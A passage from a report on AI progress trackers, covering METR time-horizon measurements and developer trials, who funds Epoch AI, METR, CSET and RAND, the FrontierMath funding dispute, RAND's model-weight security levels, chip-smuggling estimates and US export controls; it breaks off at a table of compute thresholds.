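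Leading models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so it may explain part of the rapid growth over that period. It can't explain the growth in the nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, when horizons rose from 60 to 320 minutes, doubling about every 3.7 months.

### What a horizon means for real work

A model's horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a person. The most common mistake is to read it as the time an AI can work unattended. A model with a 12-hour horizon usually finishes a 12-hour task much faster than a person would, because it takes fewer steps and writes code more quickly. A model also cannot reach a long horizon by doing many short tasks in a row. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a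 thousand people could each do one.

The measured length of a task also depends on who is timed. METR's testers are skilled, but they are new to the code they work on. Kwa and colleagues tested a few real problems from METR's own software and found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If that ratio held generally, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of an experienced maintainer's work. METR accepts the point and suggests thinking of its tasks as work for a new hire or a freelancer.

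Leaving out failed human attempts, by contrast, makes horizons look shorter. If several people give up on a task and one finishes it in two hours, METR counts it as a two-hour task, though most people would need longer. ErnestScribbler found that taking the failures into account would raise horizons by 28 to 47%. Writing for METR in January 2026, one of the method's main developers agreed that this would raise the estimated task lengths, but explained that testers often failed for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

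A more serious criticism is that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. They come with clear instructions, need little background knowledge and have answers that a program can score. Kwa and colleagues gave the longer tasks a point for each of 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment or a resource that can run out. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among tasks of the same length, each extra point lowered a model's success rate by about 8 percentage points. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that no model in the study passed 30% on the messier half of the tasks.

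METR replies that models improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones. This supports the trend, but only for tasks up to moderate messiness. The November report also covered work that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, and that on coding and optimisation tasks they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

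Horizons also differ greatly between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other benchmarks, including some for self-driving and computer use. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models were poor at seeing what was on it.

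Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons with OpenAI's and Google's reports of AI use inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred these horizons from models' ECI scores, so they aren't METR measurements. Part of the gap would also be expected from METR's own results. If the companies count the time of engineers who know the code well, that alone could make their figures 5 to 18 times shorter, and the messiness of real work could add to the gap.

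### Trials with working developers

A horizon measures what a model can do alone, but many people use AI as an assistant. Measuring how much time that saves requires counting the time spent writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. METR did this in a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, published in July 2025. Sixteen developers supplied 246 tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for years. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI.

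The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time on METR's tasks. The slowdown is compatible with the models' strong results on those tasks, because the developers knew their code far better than METR's contractors knew theirs, and their projects had standards for style, testing and documentation that an automatic scorer would miss. The trial shows that neither a long horizon nor users' impressions can establish that AI saves time.

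In February 2026, METR published an update on a second trial, which began in August 2025 and had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR thought that the true savings were probably larger. Some developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30 and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, so the trial probably missed the tasks where AI helped most. METR decided to redesign the experiment, and has also tried using transcripts of developers' sessions with coding agents to estimate the time saved.

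## Who pays for the tracking, and how independent it is

Trackers run expensive models, buy satellite images and pay skilled people to spend days on test tasks, then give most of the results away. Philanthropists cover most of the cost. AI companies, governments and investors pay for particular projects, and some companies also let evaluators use their models for free.

### Philanthropic grants

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mostly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It has supported four of the five trackers in the table.

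| Tracker | Funder | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Coefficient Giving | 2019 to 2021 | $101.9 million |
| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | 2022 to 2026 | $47.8 million |
| RAND | Coefficient Giving | from 2023 | at least $24.5 million |
| METR | The Audacious Project | 2024 | about $17 million |
| Stanford AI Index | Coefficient Giving | 2021 | $78,000 |

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists nine grants from Coefficient Giving between June 2022 and October 2026. The last grant, for $22.7 million, made up nearly half of the money. Epoch AI (2026) reports spending $5 million in 2025, so that grant would pay for about four and a half years at that rate. Coefficient Giving earmarked some of the earlier money, including $2.74 million for tracking data centres.

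The other donors with published amounts together gave Epoch AI $2.2 million. They include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Coefficient Giving therefore gave about 96% of the donated money that Epoch AI itemises, though the list leaves out gifts below $70,000.

CSET began with a single grant of $55 million over five years, awarded in January 2019, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Two more grants, of $8 million and $38.9 million, followed in 2021. CSET also names the Hewlett Foundation, a university network for public interest technology and Georgetown itself as supporters.

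The RAND gifts came with few conditions. In April 2023, Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend as he saw fit. Matheny had been CSET's first director. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million that October, which Matheny divided among a technology policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for China studies and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* records a later gift of $6 million, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records one of $2.5 million. Much of this money paid for things other than tracking AI. RAND is also far larger than the other trackers, so it depends less on any one donor.

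METR's first large grant came from a different group of donors, the Audacious Project, which brings together funders such as the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of it was for METR. METR now names more than a dozen other funders, including The Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Coefficient Giving isn't among them, although the list is incomplete.

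Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — AI Index* records only $78,000 in funding for the Index, from 2021. *AI Index*, a secondary source, lists Google, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and the US National Science Foundation among the funders of the 2026 edition. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) calls the Index independent, but four of the 18 people on its steering committee have posts at companies that develop AI models: Anthropic, Google, Salesforce and AI21 Labs.

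### What the funders want

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, which closed in April 2025, explains why a funder worried about catastrophes would pay for benchmarks. Experts disagree about how fast AI will improve, so some governance proposals rely on "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to pause training, tighten security or take some other step if its model reaches a certain level of capability. Such a promise is useless without a way to tell when the model has reached that level, which benchmarks are meant to provide.

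Open Philanthropy thought the tests weren't good enough for this. There were too few hard tests of dangerous capabilities, and researchers didn't understand how different capabilities grow or relate to one another. Outside evaluators also had too little access to models, and Open Philanthropy expected tighter security to reduce that access further.

For new benchmarks, Open Philanthropy wanted tasks that would challenge world-class experts and take them days, particularly in AI research, cyberattacks and undermining human oversight. It also wanted tests that could "rule in" a risk as well as rule it out, which meant tests so demanding that a pass would be strong evidence of danger. Simple hacking exercises don't meet that standard, because a model that fails them is probably not a dangerous hacker, but one that passes may still be harmless.

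Other parts of the request were broader. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Robust AI benchmarks* describes one resulting grant of $1.92 million over two years for ways of measuring capability that depend less on factors such as a model's writing style.

A funder with these priorities can change the public record without altering any result. If money is available for tests of hacking but not of tax advice, for example, the public will learn more about hacking. General support, such as most of RAND's gifts, gives the recipient more say over what to test.

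### Paid work for companies, governments and investors

Epoch AI also sells research and advice. Its list of clients may omit jobs worth less than $30,000.

| Client | Work listed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Developing FrontierMath (2024/25); a FrontierMath data audit and a verifier for Open Problems (2026) |
| Google DeepMind | A joint report (2024/25); model evaluations (2025); testing a mathematics assistant (2026) |
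| xAI | Model evaluations (2025) |
| Anthropic | A small pilot for a new benchmark (2024) |
| EU AI Office | Technical consultations (2026) |
| UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Consultations (2024/25) |
| Bridgewater's AIA Labs | Consultations (2025/26) |
| Sequoia Capital Global Equities | Research on trends in reinforcement learning (2025) |

METR and the AI Index are clients too. METR paid for work on a software engineering benchmark, and the AI Index commissioned research on the cost of developing AI.

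Epoch AI doesn't publish what each client pays, and its totals aren't enough to work out its income from commissioned projects. It raised $10.3 million from donors and clients in 2025. The gifts it lists for that year add up to almost $10 million, which would leave only about $350,000 from 13 commissioned projects and all the small donors. That seems too little, so Epoch AI may count large grants over several years rather than all at once.

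Its rules for choosing clients require full editorial independence over anything it can publish, and prices at least as high as commercial consultants charge, so that donors don't subsidise companies. It prefers projects with public results but makes exceptions, for instance when a government wants advice on a sensitive topic. It also prefers clients who make important decisions about AI, which leads it towards working for the companies it measures.

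METR has a stricter policy and takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models for evaluations, research and engineering. A small part of its income comes from a contract to help the European AI Office assess the risk of humans losing control of AI, and the UK's AI Security Institute is one of its donors.

### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI's worst conflict over funding concerned FrontierMath, its benchmark of original mathematics problems. The technology investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot, after which Epoch AI approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch AI can test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the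 questions and answers with anyone else.

The agreement also prevented Epoch AI from publicly revealing OpenAI's involvement without permission. Epoch AI asked for permission before it launched the benchmark in November 2024, but didn't get it until shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December. For more than a month, readers had no way to know that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

OpenAI then reported that o3 had solved 25% of FrontierMath, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch AI updated its paper to disclose the partnership, but didn't mention that OpenAI owned the problems and had the solutions. Epoch AI explained this only in January 2025, after contributors and other researchers had raised concerns.

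Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know who was paying. OpenAI's terms don't excuse this, because they allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Epoch AI accepted that it should have been more open with them. Some contributors might have refused to help an AI company, or asked for more money, if they had known.

Apart from the secrecy, OpenAI's access gave it opportunities its competitors lacked. A company with the questions and answers could train on them, or try many versions of a model and announce the one that did best. When OpenAI announced o3's score, Epoch AI was still finalising a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't receive, so nobody could use that set to check the score. Open Philanthropy's request for proposals quotes the 25% score but includes a footnote with the caveat that OpenAI ran the test itself,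 used much more compute and had access to the benchmark.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. It now also publishes a list of its funders and clients. OpenAI also commissioned Tier 4, but this time Epoch AI held back some of the problems. OpenAI's models did no better on the problems the company had than on those held back.

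In the client list, OpenAI's entry for 2026 includes a FrontierMath data audit. Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the benchmark's problems that year. OpenAI, which benefits from high scores, therefore apparently paid for checks on the answer key. The corrections were needed, and mathematicians checked the suspected errors, but readers should know about the payment when they compare scores from before and after the audit.

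### One funder for researchers, policy groups and officials

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed fellows working on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. In December, Politico reported on RAND, which had received $16 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Critics have since complained more broadly that a single fortune funds the evidence, the groups that turn it into policy proposals, and some of the staff who advise on those proposals inside government.

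The grant records support much of this. Open Philanthropy lists support for Epoch AI alongside $3.6 million for research on AI trends at MIT, $3 million for the Centre for the Governance of AI, $2.3 million for advocacy by the group Global Shield, about $241,000 for an initiative on chip export controls, and money for a fellowship in EU technology policy. Its grants to trackers in the first table total at least $174 million.

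People have also moved between these organisations. Helen Toner worked at Open Philanthropy before joining CSET's founding team. CSET said from the start that one of its goals was to prepare people for policy jobs, and it later reported that former staff were working for the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy investigated the founding grant to CSET and recommended several of the gifts to RAND. Muehlhauser says in Epoch AI's report on its work in 2025 that Coefficient Giving often uses Epoch AI's numbers in its own forecasts of AI progress. A mistake in those numbers could therefore affect the decisions of the organisation that pays for them, and then the work of its other grantees.

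One reply is that the funder doesn't control the research. CSET says that experts set its agenda and that its funding isn't tied to short-term projects, and Matheny chose how to spend RAND's gifts. Epoch AI says it doesn't lobby or recommend policies, though it may point out the consequences of a rule, such as how many developers a compute threshold would cover. Its staff do brief members of Congress and officials, and the facts presented can support one side of a debate even when the speaker is neutral.

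When Open Philanthropy made its first grant to CSET, it listed premature regulation among the risks and worried that CSET might cause it by drawing attention to AI, so it was not simply looking for support for more regulation. It also thought national security officials cared too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents and arms races.

These replies are more convincing about the findings than about the choice of people. Open Philanthropy backed Matheny partly because it considered him unusually attentive to the risks of new technologies. A funder that picks researchers who share its concerns doesn't need to tell them what to write. Formal conflict-of-interest rules don't help much here, because they deal with employees' private interests, while the complaint is about how many organisations depend on the same funder. Coefficient Giving requires staff who investigate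 grants to update a list of possible conflicts at least once a year, and its lawyers can recommend an independent reviewer or ask someone to step aside. An earlier summary of the rules from Open Philanthropy also includes a ban on staff trading certain shares.

How much this matters depends on the kind of claim. A critic can redo Epoch AI's compute estimate for Llama 3.1 with public numbers, whoever paid for it. A judgement about which risks deserve attention is much harder to check, and a shared outlook would have the most influence there. Epoch AI also faces a practical risk, because it would have to replace almost all of its listed donations if Coefficient Giving changed its priorities. METR's funding shows that other donors exist, but Epoch AI hasn't yet found them on a similar scale.

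### Depending on the companies being measured

METR refuses payment from AI companies but still depends on them for access to their models. In 2025, METR's head, Elizabeth Barnes, acknowledged in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that free access gave METR conflicting incentives. METR also competes with AI companies for researchers, so it needs enough donations to offer reasonable salaries. In 2025, it was willing to take donations from the companies' employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and provided less than half of its funding. It has since barred donations from anyone who works at a frontier AI company.

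METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need to work well with companies influenced the project's design, including the option for companies to withdraw without the public finding out. The companies that stayed may therefore have been those with less to hide. METR also removed some details that supported its main claims, and the published report didn't flag every such removal. METR showed companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to get their approval, and made only minor changes and additions in response.

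Evaluators keep information confidential partly because they would soon lose access to companies' models if they leaked it. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which apply to relationships with companies and funding as well as to the companies' own information. Outsiders therefore cannot judge everything that might influence METR's conclusions.

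By contrast, Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for safety risks, generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*. It won't accept fees that depend on the result, or grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Charging companies makes evaluation less dependent on philanthropy, and companies pay for their own financial audits in much the same way. But an evaluator that needs repeat business has a reason not to upset its clients, even if no single fee depends on a good result.

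Epoch AI relies on both donors and clients, and some of its results have been awkward for the clients. When it tested the released version of OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath in April 2025, it measured about 10%, compared with the 25% that OpenAI had announced. OpenAI still gave Epoch AI more work after that. xAI paid for an evaluation of Grok 4's mathematics, and Epoch AI published a score of 2% for that model on Tier 4.

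It is harder to tell whether payment influences the answers to larger questions, which require more judgement. Google DeepMind commissioned a report from Epoch AI on whether AI could keep growing at its current pace until 2030. Epoch AI concluded that the bottlenecks it examined could probably be overcome. That may well be right, but it also favours Google DeepMind, which is spending heavily on growth.

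Epoch AI also has a financial interest of its own, because it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. Its reasoning is that it would then have more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This makes sense as a hedge, since a boom in AI would probably raise the cost of staff and computing. But Epoch AI would lose money if investors read one of its reports as a sign that AI was slowing down. The holdings are part of a diversified portfolio, so the incentive may be small, but Epoch AI doesn't say on its funding page how much it has invested or in which companies.

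## Security research and its influence on export controls

Security researchers study who can obtain advanced chips and models, and what governments can do about it. They use the same measurements as other trackers and add evidence on suppliers, thieves and smugglers. Much of the best-known work came from CSET on the chip supply chain, RAND on the theft of models, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, on chip smuggling. Like Epoch AI, all three have received money from Open Philanthropy.

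### Weak points in the chip supply chain

Between 2019 and 2021, CSET studied which countries could stop China from getting advanced chips. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) divided the industry into steps such as research, design and production, and compared countries' shares of each. The United States contributed 39% of the total value, its allies and partners 53%, and China 6%.

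The effect of an export ban depends less on the total value of the trade than on whether buyers have an alternative. If companies in ten countries make a chemical and one country bans its export, buyers will order from the others. A ban works best where one or two companies make something that nobody else can. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, so the Dutch government can keep those machines out of China without help from other governments.

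*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021), a companion policy brief, argued that American security benefits when China depends on imported chips, and that the United States and its allies should therefore deny China the machines for making advanced chips. They could go on selling it most chips but refuse sales for harmful uses. Allies would have to cooperate, because Dutch and Japanese companies could otherwise sell China much of what American companies no longer could.

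### Protecting a trained model

A government that can't get enough chips to train a model might steal a trained model instead. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) examines how developers could protect their models' weights. It cites the Stanford AI Index's estimate that training GPT-4 cost $78 million. Running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so a thief with a stolen copy could generate more than 15 trillion tokens for the price of training GPT-4.

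RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and 6 government security specialists. It sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, listed methods of stealing model weights, and looked for real examples of each method. The experts then estimated which attackers could use which methods and commented on drafts of the results. RAND used this work to define five security levels.

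| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in most of their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable states, even in most of their top-priority operations |

RAND's advice includes keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, and hiring outsiders to test the defences. RAND thought that the off-the-shelf products available in 2024 could not protect a system connected to the internet from a determined and capable state.

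The levels are based on expert judgement, and most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the methods. It is also hard for outsiders to check which level a developer has reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, but noted that no company says so publicly.

### Counting smuggled chips

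Smugglers don't report their sales, so Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, had to work from press reports and adverts. On three Chinese websites, they found 57 adverts for servers containing banned chips and 75 for individual chips. Some sellers gave their stock, which averaged 1,200 chips for server sellers and 400 for the others:

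57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 ≈ 98,000 chips

Grunewald and Fist didn't trust this figure much, because some adverts were probably fake and the largest deals are unlikely to start with an advert. For their main estimate, they multiplied the number of sellers by sales per seller. They assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month. The middle of each range, in terms of ratios, is about 75 sellers and 130 chips:

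75 sellers × 130 chips × 12 months = 117,000 chips a year

They considered a second route, in which cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia buy chips openly and send some of them on to China. They gave a 20% chance that smugglers had used both routes in 2024, and a 5% chance that their whole framework was wrong. They then ran the calculation many times with random values from each range. The median result was 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The median would be about 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year, though the share could be from 1 to 40%.

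Sales per seller is the weakest input. The average in press reports was about 200 chips a year, the bottom of the assumed range. At that rate, 75 sellers would move 15,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist allowed for much more because reporters had found single orders of 2,000 chips or more, and because the most professional smugglers may avoid attention. This is reasonable, but it makes the estimate depend heavily on sales that nobody has seen. Their 2023 forecast shows how uncertain the subject is. It gave a 50% chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024, and their later estimate was 11 times that number.

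Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extended the count to the end of 2025, by which time American prosecutors had brought several cases. It estimated that smugglers had moved chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s to China, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity.

The smuggling allegations that Epoch AI could itemise add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases make up almost 90% of that. One is the indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro. The other is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia could locate only about 86,000. The other 50,000 may be in China, but this is unproven. Epoch AI also had to guess what share of smuggling comes to light, and used a range of 10 to 80%.

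As a check, Epoch AI made a second estimate from sales inside China and got a similar result. Epoch took much of the data on sellers from Grunewald and Fist, so the estimate's agreement with their figure for 2024 isn't independent confirmation.

### The controls since 2022

Before CSET published its 2021 papers, the United States had restricted chip supplies to Huawei. In October 2022, it restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to all of China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls and has changed them repeatedly.

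| Date | Main change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Exporters need a licence to sell China advanced chips and the equipment to make them | Tighter |
| October 2023 | The licence rule extends to more chips and to Chinese-owned companies abroad | Tighter |
| January 2025 | The "AI Diffusion Rule" extends licences to most of the world and to the weights of some closed models | Tighter, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the new duties |
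| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence for the H20, a weaker chip it had designed for China | Tighter, until July 2025 |
| January 2026 | BIS considers sales of the H200 to China case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | Exporters need licences for five more countries, and BIS limits Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad | Tighter |

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia could therefore legally sell China the H800, which had slower connections. DeepSeek used H800s to train DeepSeek-V3. In October 2023, BIS removed the condition on connection speed. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes the wider package as an effort to close loopholes.

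The current limit on calculating speed is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule uses a measure called total processing performance:

total processing performance = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per number

The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. That is below the limit of 21,000, while Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000. BIS can apply the rule using numbers from a data sheet, but it needs outside estimates to find out whether the rule is working.

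Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy a chip could often rent one in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes. A new US rule makes data centres and exporters check who owns and controls their customers. It also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

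### How far the research shaped the controls

The evidence of influence is strongest for CSET. Other policy studies soon cited its supply-chain report, but the stronger evidence is that its staff joined the government. Tarun Chhabra left CSET in early 2021 to run technology policy at the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. Jason Matheny, CSET's director, moved to the White House soon afterwards, and Khan also worked at the Council. CSET's influence therefore went beyond consultation, the second level, because people who had developed its proposals worked in the government that wrote the 2022 rule.

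Researchers gain more influence by joining the government than by meeting officials or testifying. They can comment on drafts that outsiders never see, and explain to colleagues which machines a Chinese factory could replace. But an administration also hires people who already share its views. If the White House had wanted tough controls from the start, it might have hired CSET's staff because they agreed, and might have written much the same rule without them.

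The evidence is mixed for the third level, adoption. The controls on chipmaking equipment closely match CSET's proposals, and Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own in 2023, as Khan had wanted. The controls on chips went much further than the policy brief proposed. Khan had hoped to keep China as a dependent customer, but the 2022 rule cut the whole country off from the best chips.

No good public evidence supports the fourth level, that the rule would have been different without CSET. Concern about chips was already widespread. *Semiconductors* (Platzer and Sargent, 2020), a report for Congress, noted that many policymakers considered American strength in chips vital to national security. In March 2021, a national commission on AI warned that the United States depended almost entirely on foreign factories for cutting-edge chips (quoted in American Compass, 2022). However, Matheny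 was a member of that commission, so it wasn't a fully separate source of ideas.

RAND's influence on export controls is harder to show. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued the January after RAND's report, also covered model weights. It also set security requirements for approved data centres, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). But RAND had advised developers on how to guard weights, while the rule set out when they needed a licence to export them. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) attributes the rule to a broad process across several agencies.

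RAND thanks Anne Neuberger, then a deputy national security adviser, for her contributions to its report. This shows contact between RAND and the White House, but she was advising the researchers, so RAND may have picked up ideas already circulating in government.

Some of CNAS's recommendations match later policy. Grunewald and Fist wanted chip designers to add software that would let an owner prove a chip wasn't in China. A month later, the Trump administration told officials in its AI Action Plan to explore location checks, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, points out. Other recommendations backed existing proposals. Senators had introduced a bill to reward whistleblowers two months before the paper came out, and the White House had already requested the 64% budget increase for BIS that the paper supports. If Congress approved either, that would be very weak evidence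 of CNAS's influence.

The November 2026 rule is a similar case. CNAS had looked for cloud companies that might act as fronts in Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam, and the rule covers the first three. It also requires customer checks like those CNAS had recommended. But the Wall Street Journal linked the rule to the controversy over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The newspaper also called the rule "long-awaited", as quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), so the controversy may explain the rule's timing better than its content.

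### Whether the controls worked

CSET's research implied that the United States and its allies could keep a large lead in advanced computing, because China couldn't make enough good chips without their equipment. So far, the lead has lasted. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates imply that China had roughly 9% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, or 6% without the smuggled chips. In August 2026, Huawei's Horinger site had about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site.

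Chinese developers have also felt the shortage. Grunewald and Fist counted 22 notable models in Epoch AI's database that were built entirely in China by 2025 and whose hardware was known. Only two had used Chinese chips for training. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. However, American companies were also spending far more on data centres, so China would probably have been behind even without the controls.

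The lead in models is much smaller. When DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models, many commentators concluded that the controls had failed. Grunewald and Fist replied that DeepSeek had bought its H800s before BIS banned them, and that these chips performed only 10 to 30% worse than the ones they replaced. On this view, DeepSeek's success showed that the 2022 rule had a loophole and that the tighter rules needed more time.

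That reply was convincing in early 2025 but has become weaker since. Three years after BIS closed the loophole, the best Chinese open-weight models are still only some months behind the leading American ones. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Epoch AI has estimated, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute should be about 15 months behind:

log 10 ÷ log 6 = 1.29 years

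A smaller gap suggests that Chinese developers use their compute more efficiently, learn from American models' answers, or have more chips than outsiders know about. Smuggling chips and renting them abroad could both have added to their supply.

China is also replacing some American chips. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. This frees better chips for training. It doesn't show that Huawei's chips could train a leading model, because serving users is easier to spread across weaker chips than training is.

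Smuggling weakened the controls, though nobody knows by how much. Huang had earlier said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting chips, but on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was sending them to China. He also said that no company could stop smuggling alone. The testimony makes it hard to deny that smuggling happens, but Huang gave no number that would narrow Epoch AI's range.

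The prices of smuggled chips could indicate how much the controls hinder buyers. Grunewald and Fist concluded from press reports that smuggled chips in 2024 cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks. If so, the controls were only a modest obstacle for a Chinese company willing to break American law. Epoch AI, however, allows for resale prices 1.5 to 2 times what server makers charge. At those prices, a fixed budget would buy only half to two thirds as many chips.

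### The same evidence for opposing policies

Both sides of the debate over selling chips to China can cite the finding that only 2 of the 22 Chinese models were trained on Chinese chips. Grunewald and Fist take it as a sign that developers badly want American chips and have a strong reason to smuggle them, so they think the United States should enforce its controls better. Huang told the Senate that America is best served when the world's AI runs on American technology. On that view, the finding is evidence of an advantage that Nvidia could lose if it can't sell to China. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook* (2025) rejects this argument because China has tended to admit foreign companies only until it could copy their technology and push them out.

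Data on chip shortages has also led to different conclusions. CNAS (2026) used market prices to show that demand for chips had outpaced supply, which suggests that a chip sold to China is one that an American company can't have. BIS shared that concern, but allowed sales with conditions. An exporter must show that American customers won't have to wait, and can send China at most half as many of a given chip as it has shipped to those customers. If they had received a million H200s, China could get 500,000, about three quarters of what Epoch AI thinks smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, writing for CNAS, preferred renting chips to China to selling them, since the owner can cut off a renter's access. The November 2026 rule restricts renting as well.

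The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites the smuggling of more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips in three months of 2025 as a reason to pass the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks. During those months, the United States was blocking sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Epoch AI notes that the ban gave buyers more reason to turn to smugglers, and that demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when the United States lifted it. A supporter of looser controls could therefore cite the same smuggling as a reason to let Nvidia sell its weaker chips to China.

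## Compute thresholds in law

Some laws impose extra duties on developers who train a model using more than a set amount of compute, called a compute threshold. Legislators wanted to identify the most advanced models before release, and benchmark scores come too late for that because developers can't test a model until they have trained it.

In their study for the European Commission, Erben and colleagues give four reasons for basing thresholds on compute. It roughly tracks capability, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. Cloud companies could in principle check it without seeing the model's design. It also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares most small companies. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that compute is usually proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of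 training data, so one compute threshold can replace separate thresholds for parameters and data.

### The thresholds and what they trigger

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ | Report training, security measures and safety test results to the government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
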